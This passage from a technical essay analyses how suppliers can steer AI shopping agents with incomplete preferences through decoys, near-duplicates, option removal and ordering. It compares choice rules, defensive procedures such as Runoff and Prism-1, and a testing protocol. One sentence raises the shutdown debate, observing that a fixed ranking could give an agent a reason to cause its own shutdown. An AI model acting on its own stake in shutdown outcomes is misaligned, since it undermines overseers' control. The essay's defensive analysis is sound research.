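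An agent that reveals a gap in its pairwise choices cannot satisfy contraction on larger menus. Suppose it takes b from {a, b}, a from {a, b⁺}, and b⁺ from {b, b⁺}. Whatever it takes from {a, b, b⁺} conflicts with one of these choices. If it takes a, it should also have taken a from {a, b}. If it takes b, it should have taken b from {b, b⁺}, and if it takes b⁺, it should have taken b⁺ from {a, b⁺}. Adding the third option to one of these pairs therefore changes which of the two the agent takes, which gives a supplier an opportunity to steer it.

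A designer can respond in four ways: by having the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, choose at random, take nothing from some menus, or let options it doesn't take influence its choice.

### Acting on a fixed ranking

Fixed weights on the models produce a complete ranking. With a weight of 0.65 on model 1, the ranking is a⁺ (6.9), a (6.25), b⁺ (5.75), b (5.4), a⁻ (5.25), c (5) and s (2). Decoys and changes in the order of options have no effect on an agent with this ranking. The supplier can still withhold options, but to sell b it has to withhold a⁺, a and b⁺.

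The drawback is that the agent now prefers a to b, although nothing in its models justifies that trade-off. If a stands for an early shutdown and b for a late one, as in the debate about AI agents that accept being turned off, the agent then has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

A designer could also rank the options without weights, putting c first, followed by a⁺, a, a⁻, b⁺, b and s. This order respects dominance, needs no common scale, and makes the agent take c from {a, b, c}, which no weighting does. But it settles every choice between incomparable options in advance, just as arbitrarily as weights would.

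### Drawing a model at random

Suppose instead that the agent picks one of its two models at random, with equal probability, and takes the option that model ranks highest, using the other model to break ties. It takes each option half the time when choosing from {a, b}. Adding c doesn't change these probabilities, because neither model ranks c first.

This rule satisfies regularity, meaning that adding an option never raises the chance of choosing an existing one. If the option a model ranks first on the larger menu is an old one, the model also ranks it first on the smaller menu, so every draw that selects it after the addition would have selected it before. The same argument covers any agent that draws a complete ranking from fixed probabilities. *Decision Forest* (Chen and Mišić, 2019) gives an example of an increase in an existing option's share that no such agent could produce. In a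 classroom experiment by Dan Ariely, 100 students chose between two subscriptions to *The Economist*, and 32 took print and internet access for $125 over internet access alone for $59. When a print-only subscription for $125 was also available, nobody took it, but 84 took print and internet. The decoy raised expected revenue per customer from about $80 to $114.

Random-model choice also limits the effect of adding near-duplicates. If the supplier adds two variants of a, scoring (8.1, 2.9) and (7.9, 3.1), to {a, b}, a version of a still ranks highest under model 1 and b still ranks highest under model 2. The chance of getting some version of a stays at 1/2, whereas an equal draw among undominated options would raise it to 3/4.

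Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), it is cloning-consistent but fails a stronger condition, *composition-consistency*, which also requires versions of an option to split their combined chance as they would if they were the only options. With only the three versions of a on the menu, (8.1, 2.9) and (7.9, 3.1) each have a chance of 1/2. When b is added, model 2 picks b, and the chance of (7.9, 3.1) falls to zero. A supplier can therefore use b to influence which version of a the agent takes, even though it can't take sales from b by adding versions of a.

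The same paper proves that only *maximal lotteries* satisfy both composition-consistency and a condition on merging groups of voters. A lottery is maximal if, on average, at least as many models rank its result above any given option as rank that option above its result. These lotteries can violate regularity. In the earlier example, three models rank four options x, w, y, z; y, z, x, w; and z, x, w, y. On the full menu, the maximal lottery and random-model choice both give x, y and z a third each. Without y, random-model choice gives x a third and z two-thirds, but the maximal lottery always picks z, because z beats both x and w by two models to one. Adding y therefore raises the chance of x from zero to a third under the maximal lottery.

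Random-model choice still has a smaller weakness when options tie exactly. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) points out that if every voter is indifferent between two options and the rule breaks ties at random, replacing one option with several clones must lower the other's chance of winning. If two shops sell the same product at the same price, and one lists it three times, that shop gets three-quarters of the sales instead of half.

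The rule also never selects c from {a, b, c}. The agent loses nothing by this if the scores are expected values, because a coin toss between a and b dominates c. But an agent that wants a score of at least 5 under both models does lose something.

The designer must also decide how long the agent keeps the model it has drawn. If it redraws at every swap, it can go from a to b under model 2 and from b to a⁻ under model 1, so it ends with a⁻ a quarter of the time. If it draws once and keeps the model, it never makes both swaps. But it then acts on a complete ranking until the next draw, and an observer can see the gaps in its preferences only by comparing its choices on separate occasions. The agent can safely redraw only when it carries nothing over from earlier choices, because otherwise it could again end up with a⁻.

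### Choosing nothing

The deferral rule satisfies contraction without producing a complete ranking, because it chooses nothing from {a, b}. Van Hees and colleagues note that a later mechanism may then select an option, in which case the agent either does not make the selection or does not make it in the full sense. A supplier that wrote the default terms can keep them in force by adding an option that is incomparable with the agent's best one, so that the agent defers.

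Deferral is therefore only as safe as the default. A designer can make "buy nothing" the default, or have the agent return its undominated options to the user and wait. Returning only undominated options keeps dominated decoys from reaching the user, but extreme options and near-duplicates can still influence her, and she has to spend time on a choice she had delegated.

### Which moves work against which rules

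The remaining response is to let unchosen options affect the choice, but only in ways the designer can tolerate. In the next table, "yes" means the move can raise the chance that the agent ends up with an option that was already available, including the default. For near-duplicates, it means the move can raise the chance of getting some version of the copied option. The removal column covers only options that the agent had no chance of taking, since removing its likely choice affects every rule. All the agents except the default-keeping one see the whole menu at once, and they break ties by tossing a coin.

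| Rule | Dominated decoy | Extreme option | Near-duplicates | Removal | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | no | no | no | no | no |
| Random model, drawn once and kept | no | no | no | no | no |
| Undominated choice with one coin toss | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Default-keeping, one option at a time | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Deferral | no | yes, to the default | yes, to the default | yes | no |
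| Partial dominance | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Borda count | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The entries refer to examples like those above, such as adding e to {a, b} as the extreme option. Decoys and near-duplicates affect the default-keeping agent when the options arrive in random order, because each extra version of an option makes it more likely that some version of it comes first.

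The agents in the top two rows resist every move in the table, but both act on a complete ranking at the moment of choice. The gaps in an agent's preferences are more visible if it picks at random among its undominated options, and the only move in the table that works on such an agent is adding near-duplicate options.

### Procedures that protect the agent

Reading the whole menu before comparing any options helps under several choice rules. It keeps the agent from treating the first option as its default and prevents a supplier from steering it by splitting the menu into rounds. For language models, putting every option in the prompt is not enough. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that as the list gets longer, models' answers shift towards earlier options and depend less on where the correct answer is. The shift remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, so it was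 not a preference for low numbers. A long menu therefore needs to be shortened before the model makes its final choice.

An agent can remove dominated options before choosing without losing anything. A dominated decoy never changes the set of undominated options, so the selection step receives the same list with or without the decoy. This protects the Borda count and the other decoy-sensitive steps from a⁻. It does not protect minimax regret from extreme options, and it works only if the agent's preferences are transitive.

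Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, Runoff, in *Consider, Then Choose*, using models that return a probability for each option. The model first scores each option alone and keeps a shortlist, typically of three or four. It then compares the shortlisted options several times, so that each appears once in every position, and averages the results. The next table gives averages for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B over five sets of questions.

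| Method | Answers changed by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One list of all the options | 18.6% | 68.3% |
| Average over rotations of the full list | 9.3% | 70.3% |
| Runoff | 0% | 69.0% |

Dropping the weak options helps more than just balancing positions because the order of the weak options also affects the answer. When Huang and colleagues rearranged only the options outside Qwen3-8B's top three, 15.3% of its answers changed, even though the top three kept their places and letters. Rearranging only the top three changed 14.0%. They also tried Runoff in an agent that operates a computer. With Runoff, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 using one model, and 14 instead of 9 using a smaller one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Runoff selects its shortlist by score, not dominance, and a new option can still change the shortlist, so its guarantee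 covers only the order of options.

The agent should also fix its tie-breaker, whether a ranking, a set of weights or a random draw, before it sees the menu. Otherwise, the menu can influence which tie-breaker it uses. A user can help by stating her priorities in advance, but the agents in Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiments largely ignored whatever the user left out, so someone who mentions only her budget may get a cheap product with poor ratings.

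In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fix the selection step more strictly by training a model to score each option without seeing the others. They want order to make no difference, and they adopt *Luce's choice axiom*, under which adding an option leaves the ratio between the other options' chances of being chosen unchanged. If every option has some chance, these two conditions require a single number for each option. This number, v(x), can be the ratio of option x's chance to that of a fixed reference option r, because the ratio between the chances of any two options x and y is v(x)/v(y) on every menu.

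This is the probabilistic counterpart of the theorem about single choices. The numbers rank every pair of options, so in the improvement test the agent can't show the pattern of choices that reveals a gap in its preferences.

The training made little difference to average accuracy. Prism-1 scored 79.5% on Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for models trained on the same data to choose from a list. It did about four points worse on a benchmark with no counterpart in its training data. Jev, the commercial model that Rajput and colleagues tested, lost about twice as much accuracy when it scored options separately without retraining. An adversary who could add one of ten irrelevant options redirected none of Prism-1's decisions, but redirected 4% to 34% of those made by the other methods that Teng and colleagues tested.

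Two simpler remedies worked less well. After three rounds of training on shuffled lists, shuffling the options still changed about 6% of answers. Sorting the options alphabetically makes their original order irrelevant, but sorting from Z to A instead changed 7% to 8% of answers, so a seller might gain by renaming its product. Prism-1 is vulnerable to duplicate options if the agent draws options in proportion to their scores. When a and b have equal scores, adding an exact copy of a raises the chance of choosing a or its copy from 1/2 to 2/3. Choosing the option with the highest score avoids this.

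None of these procedures helps the agent choose an option that the supplier has withheld. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure determines which options are admissible, and an agent can do something similar by consulting a source the supplier doesn't control. Before it takes b, it can search for anything that scores at least 4 under model 1 and at least 8 under model 2. If it finds b⁺, it can avoid a dominated choice. If it finds only a, it has one more acceptable option but no reason to switch. Huang et al. and Teng et al. took their menus as given, so their results don't show how well such a search would work.

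### Testing an agent

A designer can test for steering by changing menus and counting how often the agent's choice changes. Rajput and colleagues' test of Jev provides a template. They fixed the questions, the added options and the analysis in advance. On bank customers' messages, Jev's top choice changed in 1.0% of identical repeats, in 5% to 6% of cases when they added an unrelated or similar option, and in 15% when they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. A test for agents with incomplete preferences could follow these steps:

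1. Write down the menus, the changes and the counting rule before the first run, and keep the same version of the model throughout.
2. Run each menu twice without changing it.
3. Run it again with the options in a different order.
4. Delete an option that the agent did not take.
5. Add a dominated decoy, an extreme option and a near-duplicate, one at a time.
6. Count a change when the agent switches between options that were on both menus. Treat near-duplicates as one option, and report separately how often the agent takes an added option.

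Most of the menus should offer incomparable options. Buchanan and Foster showed models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio dominated the other. It happened 14% of the time when one portfolio had a higher return and the other a lower risk, and 42% of the time when the two had equal utility. If they had tested only pairs in which one portfolio dominated, they would have found no effect of position.

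The Jev figures can be used to estimate how many menus the test needs. Suppose choices change in 1% of repeats and the designer wants to detect a decoy that changes 5%. Each menu appears in both conditions, so the comparison depends on menus that change in only one of them. If the changes are independent, 4.95% of menus change only with the decoy and 0.95% only on the repeat, a total of 5.9% and a difference of 4 points. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of menus is

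n = (1.96√0.059 + 0.84√(0.059 − 0.04²))² / 0.04² ≈ 287.

Because the protocol tests five changes, it uses a stricter 1% level for each, which raises the number of menus needed to about 430. At seven runs per menu, that is about 3,000 runs. Detecting an effect as large as the paraphrase's 15% would take only about 60 menus at the 5% level. If no choices change on 430 menus, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change still extends to 0.9%.

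This count does not suit an agent that tosses coins, because half its choices between a and b would change if the same menu were offered again. The designer should instead compare how often the agent takes each option on the original and altered menus. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 runs of each version.

Testing with random additions also understates how much a determined supplier could steer answers. In Teng and colleagues' experiments, one irrelevant option moved about 3% of the trained list-reading models' answers to a different original option, but the most effective of ten candidates could move about 12%. Trying ten additions also gives each answer ten chances to change at random. For Jev, the most effective addition changed 10.9% of answers, but 5.1% changed across identical copies of the question. A tester who lets the supplier try ten additions should therefore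 compare the result with ten repeats of the unchanged question.
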